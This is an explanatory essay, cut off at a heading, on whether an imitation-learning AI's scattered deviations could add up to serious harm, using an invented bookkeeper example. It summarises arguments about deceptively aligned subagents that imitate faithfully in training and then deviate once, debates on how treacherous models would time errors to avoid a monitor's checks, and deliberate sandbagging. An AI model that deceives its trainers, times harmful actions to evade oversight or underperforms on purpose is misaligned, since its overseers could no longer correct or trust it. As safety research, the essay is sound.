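# Whether an imitator's scattered deviations can add up to coherent harm

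## How a copy of a person's behaviour can differ from the original, step by step

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually that of people. Engineers use it to train robots and self-driving vehicles. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin their training in much the same way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people have written. At almost every choice, an imitator's tendencies differ slightly from those of the people it copies, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether these small, scattered differences could produce serious harm.

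### Training an imitator

The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose behaviour the system copies. The *imitator* is the system, which learns to choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would, given everything that has happened so far. It learns probabilities because people do not always act the same way in similar circumstances, and a faithful copy has to reproduce that variation. Each choice the imitator makes is a *step*.

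Suppose a company wants to train an imitator to take over from its bookkeeper, using records of her work. In a year she makes ten thousand small entries, most of them receipts to file under one heading or another, and authorises twenty large payments. At each step in the records, the imitator receives the history so far and assigns a probability to each action the bookkeeper could take. The lower the probability it gave to the action she took, the larger its penalty, and a training algorithm adjusts the imitator to reduce that penalty. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 if the imitator gave her action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Roboticists call this procedure behavioural cloning.

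The same reasoning applies when the actions are not ledger entries. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats text generation and imitation learning as one mathematical problem, with each token (a word or a piece of a word) as an action. The chatbots now in use, however, are only partly imitators. As Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the leading language models are reinforcement learners. Their developers start with a purely predictive "base" model, which is an imitator in the strict sense, and train it further to earn a reward, while a penalty keeps it close to the base model.

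### Deviation at a single step

A *deviation* is a difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities at one step. *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence* (Nobel, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, defines the two standard measures of its size.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the bookkeeper files receipts for taxis to client dinners under "travel" half the time and under "entertainment" the other half, while the imitator chooses "travel" with probability 0.55 and "entertainment" with probability 0.45. The total variation distance is 0.05. If someone links the two sets of choices as closely as these probabilities allow, the bookkeeper and the imitator will disagree on one such receipt in twenty.

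Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two probabilities of each action by their ratio. For a demonstrator with probabilities P and an imitator with probabilities Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a that are possible at the step. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. For the taxi receipt the sum is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

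KL divergence matters here because training reduces it. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that minimising the expected KL divergence from the expert is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions. The log loss is still a different number from the divergence, and *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) splits the expected loss into the demonstrator's own unpredictability (her entropy) and the imitator's KL divergence from her. On taxi receipts, even a perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.693, because the bookkeeper's choice is a coin toss. The imitator with the 55/45 habit has an average loss of 0.698. A developer who compares two imitators on the same records can therefore tell which is closer to the bookkeeper, but cannot tell from the loss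 alone how far away either is.

The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and for rare actions the difference is large. For example, the bookkeeper might approve a request to send a large sum to an unknown account with a probability of one in a billion, and the imitator with a probability of one in a hundred. The total variation distance is then 0.01, a fifth of the figure for the taxi receipt. The KL divergence is 0.010 nats with the bookkeeper's distribution first, as in the formula above, and 0.15 nats with the imitator's first. If the bookkeeper would never approve the request, the imitator-first figure becomes infinite, while the bookkeeper-first figure barely changes.

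Training uses the demonstrator-first order because the records contain only what the bookkeeper did. This order penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out something she does, but only mildly for leaving a little probability on something she would never do. The opposite order is more useful for a safety guarantee. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) bound the divergence with the imitator first. They remark that this allows events that only the demonstrator would cause but excludes events that only the imitator would cause.

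### From one step to a whole sequence

A year of bookkeeping is one long sequence of steps, and KL divergence extends to sequences by a simple rule. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The result is the chain rule:

KL(whole sequence) = E[KL at step 1] + E[KL at step 2] + … + E[KL at step T].

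E is the average over the histories that could have led to the step, weighted by how often the distribution written first would produce them. The world's contribution, such as which receipts arrive on which day, cancels out if the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. Cohen and colleagues call a setting with this property fair. For total variation distance, the sum of the distances for the steps is only an upper bound on the distance for the sequence, even when the steps are independent of one another, as Nobel shows.

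A hundred taxi receipts at 0.005 nats each come to half a nat. An imitator could also reach half a nat by matching the bookkeeper exactly on every receipt and then approving, with a probability of 39%, one large payment that she would certainly refuse. The chain rule gives both imitators the same total, so we can't tell from the total whether the deviation is spread over many steps or concentrated in one. The proved bounds address what a given total permits.

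During training, the histories the imitator sees come from the bookkeeper's records. Once it works alone, its own earlier entries make up the history, and a mistake can lead it into situations that the records never covered. This causes what researchers call compounding error.

### Sustained and directed deviation

An imitator's deviations are *sustained* if they continue over many steps, and *directed* if they favour the same outcome. Either property can occur without the other, but people who argue about imitators often conflate the two when they call error "consistent" or "systematic".

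| | Undirected | Directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sustained: many steps** | Many unrelated slips. The imitator misfiles receipts and transposes digits all year, sometimes to the company's cost and sometimes to its benefit. | Many slips that favour one payee. Whenever an invoice from a certain supplier is unclear, the imitator reads the higher figure. |
| **Not sustained: a single step** | One random slip on a large payment. The imitator adds a zero to a transfer, and the money goes to whoever was next in the queue. | One well-chosen false payment. The imitator copies the bookkeeper faithfully until the largest transfer of the year, and sends that one to a false account. |

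Deviations can be directed without having a purpose. The supplier in the upper right cell may gain only because its name comes first in an alphabetical list and the imitator has a slight bias towards the first entry. Nothing inside the imitator represents the supplier's interests, yet the slips all move money towards that supplier, whereas unrelated slips tend to cancel out. A deviation at a single step is "directed" if both its timing and the action suit one particular outcome. The lower right cell shows a *timed deviation*, in which the imitator copies closely at every step except one chosen for its effect.

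The table also shows why an auditor's methods matter. An auditor who compares payments to each supplier with the previous year's has a fair chance of noticing the favoured supplier. The same comparison is of little use against the false payment, because there is nothing to find before the transfer and the money is gone afterwards.

### Deviation, harm and rare events

A deviation is a difference between probabilities, and several things have to happen before it does any damage. The imitator must first take an action the bookkeeper would not have taken, called a *wrong step*, and on most taxi receipts the 55/45 imitator does not. The wrong step must then have consequences, and filing a taxi under the wrong heading has almost none. Some departures from the bookkeeper's behaviour are even improvements, for example if she skips a check on Friday afternoons and the imitator does not. An imitator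 with no deviation at all could still do harm, because it would reproduce the thefts of a dishonest bookkeeper.

The theory of imitation learning proceeds in two stages. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) first proves that a training method predicts the expert well, then derives from this how well the system performs when it acts. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* also separates prediction from task performance, because a system that acts partly determines which situations it will meet.

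How much a deviation matters depends on what it affects. In a toy example from Cohen and colleagues, an imitator takes over choosing restaurants for three clients of an expensive travel agency. Each client wants certain features with certain probabilities, and leaves the agency once the recommendations make some other pattern more than a hundred times as likely as the one the client wants. If a client wants local specialities a third of the time and the imitator supplies them two thirds of the time, the imitator has to keep this up for roughly twenty recommendations before the client leaves. Under the same rule, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after the first restaurant without one.

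An imitator can therefore have a low average error and a high probability of causing a bad event, or the reverse. Suppose one imitator gets 1% of the bookkeeper's small entries wrong and every large payment right. It makes about a hundred mistakes a year, all easy to correct. A second imitator gets every small entry right but has a 5% chance of getting each large payment wrong. It makes about one mistake a year, so its average error is a hundred times lower, but it has a 64% chance of misdirecting at least one large payment during the year.

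Average error is the right measure when no individual step matters much. In *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A low-stakes situation can still end in disaster. Christiano describes a world full of safeguards against sudden change that nonetheless deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. The bookkeeper's small entries are close to low-stakes if someone reviews the ledger every month, but her large payments are not.

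The size of a change in probability is also a poor guide for rare events. Cohen and colleagues compare an event whose probability rises from 1% to 2% with one whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. The total variation distance is about 0.01 in both cases, but they argue that the second change should worry us far more. They reason that people already keep truly devastating events below a 1% chance, so an event that human conduct makes extremely rare may be rare for a very good reason. This presumption about how people manage risk will not hold for every rare event. For example, the bookkeeper has probably never filed a receipt in green ink, but doing so would be harmless. The presumption still explains why a guarantee about average error gives little comfort when one payment can ruin the company.

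### The question and three answers to it

There are three answers to whether an imitator's deviations, each small or rare, can add up to serious and coherent harm. The first is that such harm takes many deviations in the same direction, more than a good imitator would produce. Cohen and Hutter (2025) support this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that a system that took total control of humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, though they make the claim only for extinction. The second is that one wrong step can be enough. Michael Cohen considered this possibility in a 2021 online debate with Christiano, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where he assumed for the sake of argument that a "treacherous" model, one that predicts people accurately until an error would serve its own ends, "will err once". The third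 is that imperfect copies become dangerous when someone combines many of them into a larger system. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as the person, but doubts that this holds when the copies are inexact and no single copy understands what the whole system is doing.

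## The case that serious harm takes many deviations in the same direction

To defraud the company, the bookkeeper's imitator would usually have to make several errors that fit together, and errors from imperfect copying have no particular reason to do so. People who hold this view expect an imitator's mistakes to be scattered, and they think scattered mistakes cannot produce the largest harms. Their most careful arguments are about human extinction.

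### No person has ever done anything like it

Cohen and Hutter made this case in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They note that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, meaning enough power to leave everyone else defenceless, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be easy to tell from a human, but training pushes the imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell from a human's. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a prediction of extinction from imitation should surprise us, and that anyone who makes it should carefully defend every step.

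The argument does not cover lesser harms such as theft, which people do commit and a good imitator would copy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. The people who wrote the models' training text have goals and are not always benign, so a model may infer that a certain type of person would have a particular goal, and then write text that pursues it. The concern is greater if the system is more capable than those people, or can act faster and on a larger scale.

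Even for extinction, one half of the argument is weaker than the other. Nobody has gained total control over humanity, but that is weak evidence that people wouldn't take it, since nobody has been able to and many have taken as much power as they could get. An imitator that runs in thousands of fast copies might have opportunities that no demonstrator ever had, and we can't learn from the records what people would do with them. The claim that few people would accept extinction is stronger, because extinction would kill their own families and friends, but it is still an extrapolation from how people behave with far less power.

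Cohen had defended a broader version of the view in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion from 2019 about whether many fast imitations of people could safely be put to work. He argued that small to moderate errors in an imitation's values "don't seem world-ending", because an imitation that is slightly wrong about what people value is still far from indifferent to human life. He thought it would also plan as people do, lazily and with common sense. If its tasks were within human ability and everyone involved was fairly content, it would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion. He expected most of a good imitator's remaining error to lie in quirks of human behaviour, not in anything important to the task.

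Wei Dai asked Cohen what an imitation would do once it realised that it was an imitation, and whether imitations that managed other imitations might develop ambitions to reshape the world. Cohen approached such questions by asking what the real people would do if they had to choose the action themselves. If the demonstrators were well-adjusted, he did not expect everyone to end up dead, however strange their circumstances became. But this answer assumes that the imitator still predicts its demonstrators well in circumstances that did not arise during training.

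Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason to doubt that an imitator's errors would be mild. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. She does not become drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at the job. Similarly, a system that predicts many different people need not resemble any of them inside. Cohen and Hutter's argument still holds while the imitation is accurate, because it concerns only behaviour. But when the imitation fails, an inhuman predictor need not fail in a human way, which weakens the support for Cohen's expectation of slightly wrong values.

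### Where a common direction would have to come from

If errors scatter by default, something has to push them in the same direction before they can do great harm. Christiano stated the premise in his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, while defending a scheme for combining many weak agents. In his view, systems become misaligned only because specific optimisation pressures make them so. An optimisation pressure is any process that searches through possible behaviours and keeps those that score well on some measure. Imitation training is such a process, but it rewards accurate prediction of people, so the danger would have to come from some other pressure, perhaps one that arises inside the trained network.

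Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is about that possibility. They rebut six arguments, most of which describe a goal-directed subroutine that forms within an imitator and takes over its behaviour. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky argued that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to. Those decisions must serve the goal of accuracy, and controlling humanity would help achieve it, as it would most goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine would have no reason to think it could affect humanity, because it has only observed its choices affecting the computation around it. A model of the world in which its influence stops there explains all its observations, and is simpler than one that also specifies how its choices would alter events on Earth. The subroutine may need to know a great deal about Earth to predict people, but it can treat Earth as something it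 only observes.

Yudkowsky's shorter argument, from 2023, is that if an imitator can simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal, then the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. An imitator may well work out the bookkeeper's plan for finishing the tax return on time, but it uses that plan to predict her next entry, so the plan affects the world only through entries she would make herself. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why the imitator would carry out a plan that belonged to the reasoning subroutine instead of the bookkeeper.

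In a third argument, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator that favours simple explanations might learn superhuman planning from human examples. Cohen and Hutter respond that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and no human in the data has ever planned in a way that leads to taking over the world. Cohen had already made this point to Krueger in *Just Imitate Humans?*, where he said that a predictor that weighs hypotheses by how well they fit would immediately discard the idea that it was watching a superhuman planner, because such a planner would have behaved very differently.

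Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was not sure how decisive it was. He pictured neural networks learning partly through sudden insights. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned the shortcuts and restrictions of human planning, which would leave "a dangerous window of time." Further training should close that window, and an imitator that is still learning from records does not usually act in the world. The worry therefore applies mainly to a system deployed too early or given a kind of task it had little training on.

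### The deceptive alignment argument

A hidden subroutine that causes no errors during training would do the most damage to this view. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues described one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. A *deceptively aligned* mesa-optimiser performs well in training only because good performance helps it towards some other goal. It is likely to stop cooperating once it believes that nobody will modify it for doing so.

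The 2019 paper illustrates this with reinforcement learning, but Hubinger holds that it applies to any kind of machine learning, so Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument for an imitator. In their version, the network contains a goal-directed part, the subagent. It believes that it lives in a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training alter the network's parameters, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. During training it has the network imitate people accurately, so that its own parameters stay unchanged. After training it acts on its own goal, which would produce a timed deviation. In the training records, this network looks just like an honest one.

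Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would come to hold these beliefs. Training preserves a subagent only to the extent that it helps the network predict people, and for that it needs to understand only the computation it belongs to, which ends when the network produces its output and training adjusts the parameters. The subagent does not need to believe in a world that continues after the adjustment, and it has never observed the network affecting the outside world. It also does not need a belief about which part of the world it is, since existing planning programs appear to work without one.

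They also doubt that a subagent could protect its own parameters. A deceptive network must contain a part, which they call the subimitator, that works out what a person would do. During training, the subagent only directs the subimitator to this task and approves the result. This role is so simple that the network would do better in training if a constant "yes" replaced the subagent and the subagent's parameters were used for something helpful, such as identifying exceptions. The subagent can do little to stop this, because in effect it can only approve or not approve, and approving is very unlikely to leave all of its many parameters unchanged.

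The reply is less secure if the subagent and the subimitator share parameters, as they can in some network designs. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and is then trained only on pictures. Its ability to name artists will decay as the shared parameters become specialised for pictures. They expect a subagent's unused ability to withhold approval to decay in the same way, though they say this is "not a knockdown argument".

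The reply about beliefs is stronger for an imitator of bookkeeping than for an imitator of text. Internet text includes detailed accounts of how engineers train and deploy neural networks, and a system has to model what such text describes to predict it well. Cohen and Hutter can accept this, since they claim only that a subagent has no need to apply the knowledge to itself. But a belief can arise without being needed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. That evidence is hard to apply to pure imitators, because the leading language models have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

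The reply about parameters implies that training tends to remove a subagent, but not how quickly. If the subagent uses only a few parameters, the network may gain little from reusing them, and training may end before it does. The picture analogy also fits some of the subagent's abilities better than others. Training never exercises its ability to withhold approval, so that ability may well decay, but an imitator uses the subagent's planning skill every time it predicts a person who plans. The two replies still show that imitation training is unlikely to produce a deceptive subagent, which is enough to support the paper's claim that imitation is "probably" safe.

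### The arithmetic of a five-step plan

Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection the scattering of errors could give. Suppose the bookkeeper's imitator takes ten thousand steps a year and makes an error in one step out of a hundred. A certain fraud requires five errors in order: registering a false supplier, attaching a bank account to it, entering an invoice, marking the invoice as approved and releasing the payment. At each stage, only one error in a thousand is the one the fraud needs next, so the probability of making the needed error at any given step is one in 100,000.

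There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five steps out of ten thousand. For any one choice, the probability that the five needed errors occur at exactly those steps is (10⁻⁵)⁵, or 10⁻²⁵. Adding up all the choices gives an upper limit on the probability that the imitator completes the fraud:

P ≤ 8.3 × 10¹⁷ × 10⁻²⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸.

That is about 8 in 100 million. For a harm that needs only one such error, the probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10.

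These figures treat the errors as independent. Suppose instead that each needed error makes the next one 50% likely, perhaps because the imitator treats its own false entry as genuine and continues from it. The first error is as rare as before, but each later step only halves the probability. The five-step fraud now succeeds roughly 6 times in 1,000, more than 70,000 times as often as with independent errors.

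| Errors the plan needs | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if each makes the next 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 2 | about 5 in 1,000 | about 5 in 100 |
| 3 | about 2 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| 4 | about 4 in 1 million | about 1 in 100 |
| 5 | about 8 in 100 million | about 6 in 1,000 |

The small figure at the bottom of the middle column also depends on how long the imitator runs. Over a million steps instead of ten thousand, an imitator with independent errors would make ten of the needed errors on average, and would complete the five-step fraud with a probability of about 97%. The probability is this high because a half-finished fraud in the example can be continued after any delay. If a reviewer corrects mistakes quickly enough that all five errors have to fall within a hundred steps of one another, the probability drops to about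 4 in 10 trillion, even over a million steps.

### What the small probability rests on

The view depends on three assumptions: that the harm takes several steps, that errors are independent, and that nothing selects among them.

Deviations in any organised system are probably not independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper about what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how safety science moved beyond the "Swiss cheese" model, which pictures safeguards as slices of cheese and an accident as a moment when the holes happen to line up. That model assumes that failures are random, whereas the paper argues that risk depends on how a system is built. In the bookkeeper's office, one badly designed form could lead the imitator to accept a false supplier, a false account and a false invoice together. The probability of the fraud would then be close to the probability that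 someone submits the form.

Selection can undo the protection even when errors are independent. In the fraud example, only one error in a thousand is useful to the plan. If some process favoured useful errors until they made up one in ten, the imitator would have about a 97% chance of completing the five-step fraud within a year. It would still make only one error in a hundred steps, so monitoring its error rate would not reveal the change.

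Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, have made the most developed argument that training need not select in this way. They propose a system called the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. A guardrail uses these estimates to block actions that are too likely to cause a specified harm. For the guardrail to allow a difficult harmful plan, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in many answers, or by a very large amount, and keep those answers consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues call this outcome a "needle in a haystack", which a system can find reliably only if some signal guides it there.

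They turn this into a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by up to a hundred, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues prove the bound under stated assumptions but do not measure C or R. They argue that R is small because dangerous behaviour takes a lot of coordination, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause after deployment.

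The second argument partly applies to an imitator that learns from fixed records, because its training does not reward consequences either. The first applies less well. Bengio and colleagues designed the Predictor not to imitate people because they think a system that copies human text may also copy human drives such as self-preservation. Such drives could push even a perfect imitator's actions in the same direction without any selection for harm.

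Developers can also select for consequences without meaning to, as when a company trains twenty imitators and keeps the one that earns the most after deployment. The requirements for the Predictor rule out such choices. Reinforcement learning selects for consequences much more strongly, and Cohen and Hutter say that their argument does not extend to agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term. They regard such agents as a serious extinction risk and want regulators to treat them separately. Their argument therefore applies to base models, and only indirectly to the chatbots companies build from them.

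An imitator might also come under selection after its training ends. The main argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an online discussion from February 2026, concerns AI systems that keep making discoveries for a very long time without human input. Such a system must decide which new ideas to keep. Its errors will compound if it keeps whatever seems right, but if it keeps what works, results in the world will shape its behaviour and the influence of imitation will fade as new material accumulates. Another participant thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character, with continued maintenance, would withstand this pressure.

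The number of steps a harm requires makes the largest difference. Bengio and colleagues define harm to include only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and they exclude damage from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The assumption that harm takes many steps is safest for the outcome Cohen and Hutter discuss, total control over humanity, which would presumably take a great many actions. It fails for a company that one transfer could ruin. In the example, that company faces a risk of about one in ten each year, even though the imitator's errors are independent and nothing selects among them.

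## The case that one wrong step can be enough

A single deviation by an imitator can ruin a company in two ways. The imitator can make a random error in an action that nobody can undo, or it can copy the demonstrator faithfully except for one deviation at a moment chosen for its effect.

### A random slip and a timed deviation

Suppose the bookkeeper's imitator makes one error a year, which is equally likely to fall on any of its ten thousand small entries and twenty large payments. The chance of an error on a large payment that year is 20 in 10,020, or about 1 in 500. A second imitator also makes one error a year, but always on the largest payment. The two have the same error rate, but the second loses the company its largest payment in the first year.

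More accurate training reduces the first risk. An imitator that gets one step in a hundred wrong has an 18% chance of making an error on at least one of the twenty large payments. If it gets one step in ten thousand wrong, the chance is 0.2%. Lowering the average error reduces the second risk much less, because that risk comes from a single error that may never appear in training.

The second imitator's false payment is a timed deviation, a single act directed at a goal. The argument that serious harm takes many deviations in the same direction assumes that a harmful plan is visible in a series of actions. This imitator plans internally while making the entries the bookkeeper would have made, and only its last action differs.

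Imperfect training is enough to explain a random slip, but a timed deviation requires something in the imitator that can recognise a good moment to deviate and wait for it. Cohen and Hutter's replies to the deceptive alignment argument are reasons to doubt that imitation training produces such a thing. In their 2021 debate, Cohen and Christiano supposed that it exists and argued about when it would act.

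### How a treacherous model would choose its moment

The debate *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* concerned the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. This imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted her. When the plausible candidates make different predictions, it asks her what to do. Some candidates may be treacherous, meaning that they predict accurately until a false prediction would advance a goal of their own. Cohen assumed that each treacherous candidate would err only once, whereas in reinforcement learning it could err repeatedly in predictions about actions the system does not take.

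Christiano's first worry was how often the imitator would have to ask. He imagined N candidates, one honest and the rest treacherous, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the treacherous models predict the same catastrophic action and only the honest model is right. At each of the other decisions, one treacherous model is wrong and the rest of the models are right. In both cases one model disagrees with all the others, so the imitator can't tell the cases apart and has to ask every time. With a thousand candidates it needs a thousand answers, and Christiano thought the realistic number would be astronomically larger.

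Cohen accepted the logic but found the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so each answer from the demonstrator would eliminate a large share of them. If each answer removed half, about twenty answers would reduce a million candidates to one. He allowed that this phase might end, leaving only models that can predict the demonstrator perfectly and err on purpose. But some moments are much better for treachery than others, so he expected many of these models to err at the same moments, and a single answer would then expose them together.

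Christiano doubted that competent models would crowd together like this. He argued that if an error at the best moment is 99.99% likely to be discovered, a model would do better to choose a less valuable moment with a lower risk of discovery. Cohen replied that spreading out would help treacherous models as a group, because it would exhaust people's capacity to answer, but that no single model would gain by doing its share. He compared them to firms that compete until their profits vanish. Christiano answered that such firms have nowhere else to sell, whereas he thought treacherous models were more like firms that can choose among many countries and would avoid the most crowded ones.

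He then argued for a minimum loss. Suppose people are willing to answer only a billion questions, and there are a billion competent treacherous models. The damage will be at least as great as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery allows. If it were less, some model would have missed a better opportunity that nobody was checking. How bad this is depends on how many dangerous opportunities there are. In the bookkeeper's company only the twenty large payments are dangerous, so an owner who checks all twenty risks nothing worse than a false receipt. But if a system makes billions of dangerous decisions, a billion questions can't cover them all.

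Cohen objected that the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* can tell when to check, because the treacherous models make their predictions first and their disagreement with the honest model triggers the question. As long as an honest model remains among the plausible candidates, a false prediction is caught this way and the attempt fails. A treacherous model could wait in case others deviate first and the operators eventually loosen the rule. Or it could slightly raise the probability of an action it mildly favors, among those the demonstrator might take anyway. Under Cohen's safeguard, then, a treacherous model would have to replace its timed deviation with small ones it could sustain.

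Evan Hubinger, who also took part, asked why the models would not coordinate by all copying the demonstrator perfectly until the imitator stopped consulting the true model, and then erring together. Cohen replied that the imitator would never stop consulting the true model if its threshold for consulting a model were low enough. He also thought cooperation unlikely, because a model that erred before the others would benefit just as much from their continued copying.

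Much depends on how much weight the treacherous models start with relative to the honest ones. Christiano would not have been surprised if an honest model took 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight in a system that favours short descriptions, so the treacherous model would start with about 10³⁰ times the weight. The number of questions could grow in proportion, which would make the method unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is simpler, because a treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, as when a short program generates a long one and runs it.

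The dispute is about an imitator that compares rival predictions and consults a person before it acts. A typical language model is a single network without this safeguard. Christiano expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. A treacherous model in such a system would only have to wait until a false prediction was useful, without competing with other models for a moment when its prediction would go unchecked.

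### The low-stakes setting

Christiano's low-stakes setting assumes that no small number of decisions matters much, which rules out serious harm from either a random slip or a timed deviation. It also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If they try, people have time to collect new data and retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

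He gives the idea a mathematical form. A system makes T decisions, y[1] to y[T]. U[t](y) is the expected value of the outcome if the system chooses y at step t and then behaves as people would want at every later step. The bound ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make:

U[t](y) − U[t](y′) ≤ ρ, for any step t and any two choices y and y′.

The delay k is the number of steps that retraining takes, so that the system can learn from everything up to step t in time for its decision at step t + k. The target is a limit on the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as people want throughout:

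total loss ≤ O(ρk√T).

The O stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves out.

The square root comes from treating the total as a sum of single-step losses. Write y\*[t] for the choice that a well-behaved system would make at step t. Because U[t] assumes good behaviour after step t, the value of the actual choice at one step equals the value of a good choice at the next: U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]). The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

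total loss = Σ ( U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) ).

No term in the sum exceeds ρ, so a system that never learned could lose as much as ρT. A system that keeps learning should lose less and less at each step. If the learning problem is convex, which roughly means that its error surface is a single bowl, the total provably grows only in proportion to √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano thinks it reasonable to expect a similar result.

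Suppose that a wrong small entry costs the company at most $10, that k is 10 steps and that the company is worth $5 million. With the constant factor set to one, the target allows these losses:

| Situation | ρ | T | ρk√T | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small entries for one year | $10 | 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| Small entries for a hundred years | $10 | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
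| One year in which a single step could cost the whole company | $5 million | 10,000 | $5 billion | $500,000 |

The target in the last row allows a loss of a thousand times the company's value, so an imitator that ruins the company at the first opportunity still meets it. The average permitted loss falls as the system runs for longer, but it would reach $1 a step only after 2.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or 250 billion years at ten thousand steps a year.

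A long delay in retraining also weakens the target. If retraining took 800 small entries, about a month's work, the target for the first year would be $800,000. The entries could lose only $100,000 in total, so the target wouldn't rule anything out, and the company would survive only because each entry involves little money.

Christiano acknowledges this limit. He says the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. He wanted to work on finding a good training objective by itself, apart from the problem of preventing catastrophes, and he never claimed that the real world is low-stakes.

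Christiano also does not think that low stakes make a situation safe. Retraining corrects only the errors that somebody can recognise, and he warns of a slow deterioration in many tiny pieces that nobody understands. The calculation above does not rule this out, because it assumes that the trainers can measure the value of each decision exactly. Christiano says they cannot, since the evidence about which decision was best may take years to arrive.

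The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a related division, with separate arguments about irreversible threats and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many tasks. Requiring approval for each irreversible action would do little about sandbagging, and a monthly review of average performance would come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

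### A step that needs no follow-up

Since U[t] assumes good behaviour after the wrong step, a large ρ means that some decisions do harm that later good behaviour cannot repair. Some of these decisions destroy something immediately, and others start a process that continues without further deviation.

An imitator of a bookkeeper can cause repeated losses with one mistake, such as setting up a weekly transfer of $500 to the wrong account. The bank will make the transfer every week even if the imitator matches the bookkeeper in everything it does afterwards, and over a full year the loss is $26,000. But a faithful imitator also copies the bookkeeper's checks. If she compares the ledger with the bank statement every month, the imitator will too, and it may cancel the order after four or five payments. If the mistake is instead a script that deletes files overnight, the files will be gone before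 such a check takes place.

Messages do more to weaken the argument from scattered errors. The five-step fraud was improbable because the imitator had to make five matching errors itself. Suppose it sends one email asking a colleague to register a new supplier and pay the attached invoice, and she carries out the remaining steps as part of her normal work. Nobody else has to make an unusual choice, so the probability of the fraud is closer to the figure for one error than for five.

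Counting an email as perhaps a hundred tokens rather than one action does not bring back the protection of many steps, because the tokens are not independent. Once the opening words commit the imitator to the false request, the rest can be exactly what a person making a real request would write.

### A false police tip and a deleted database

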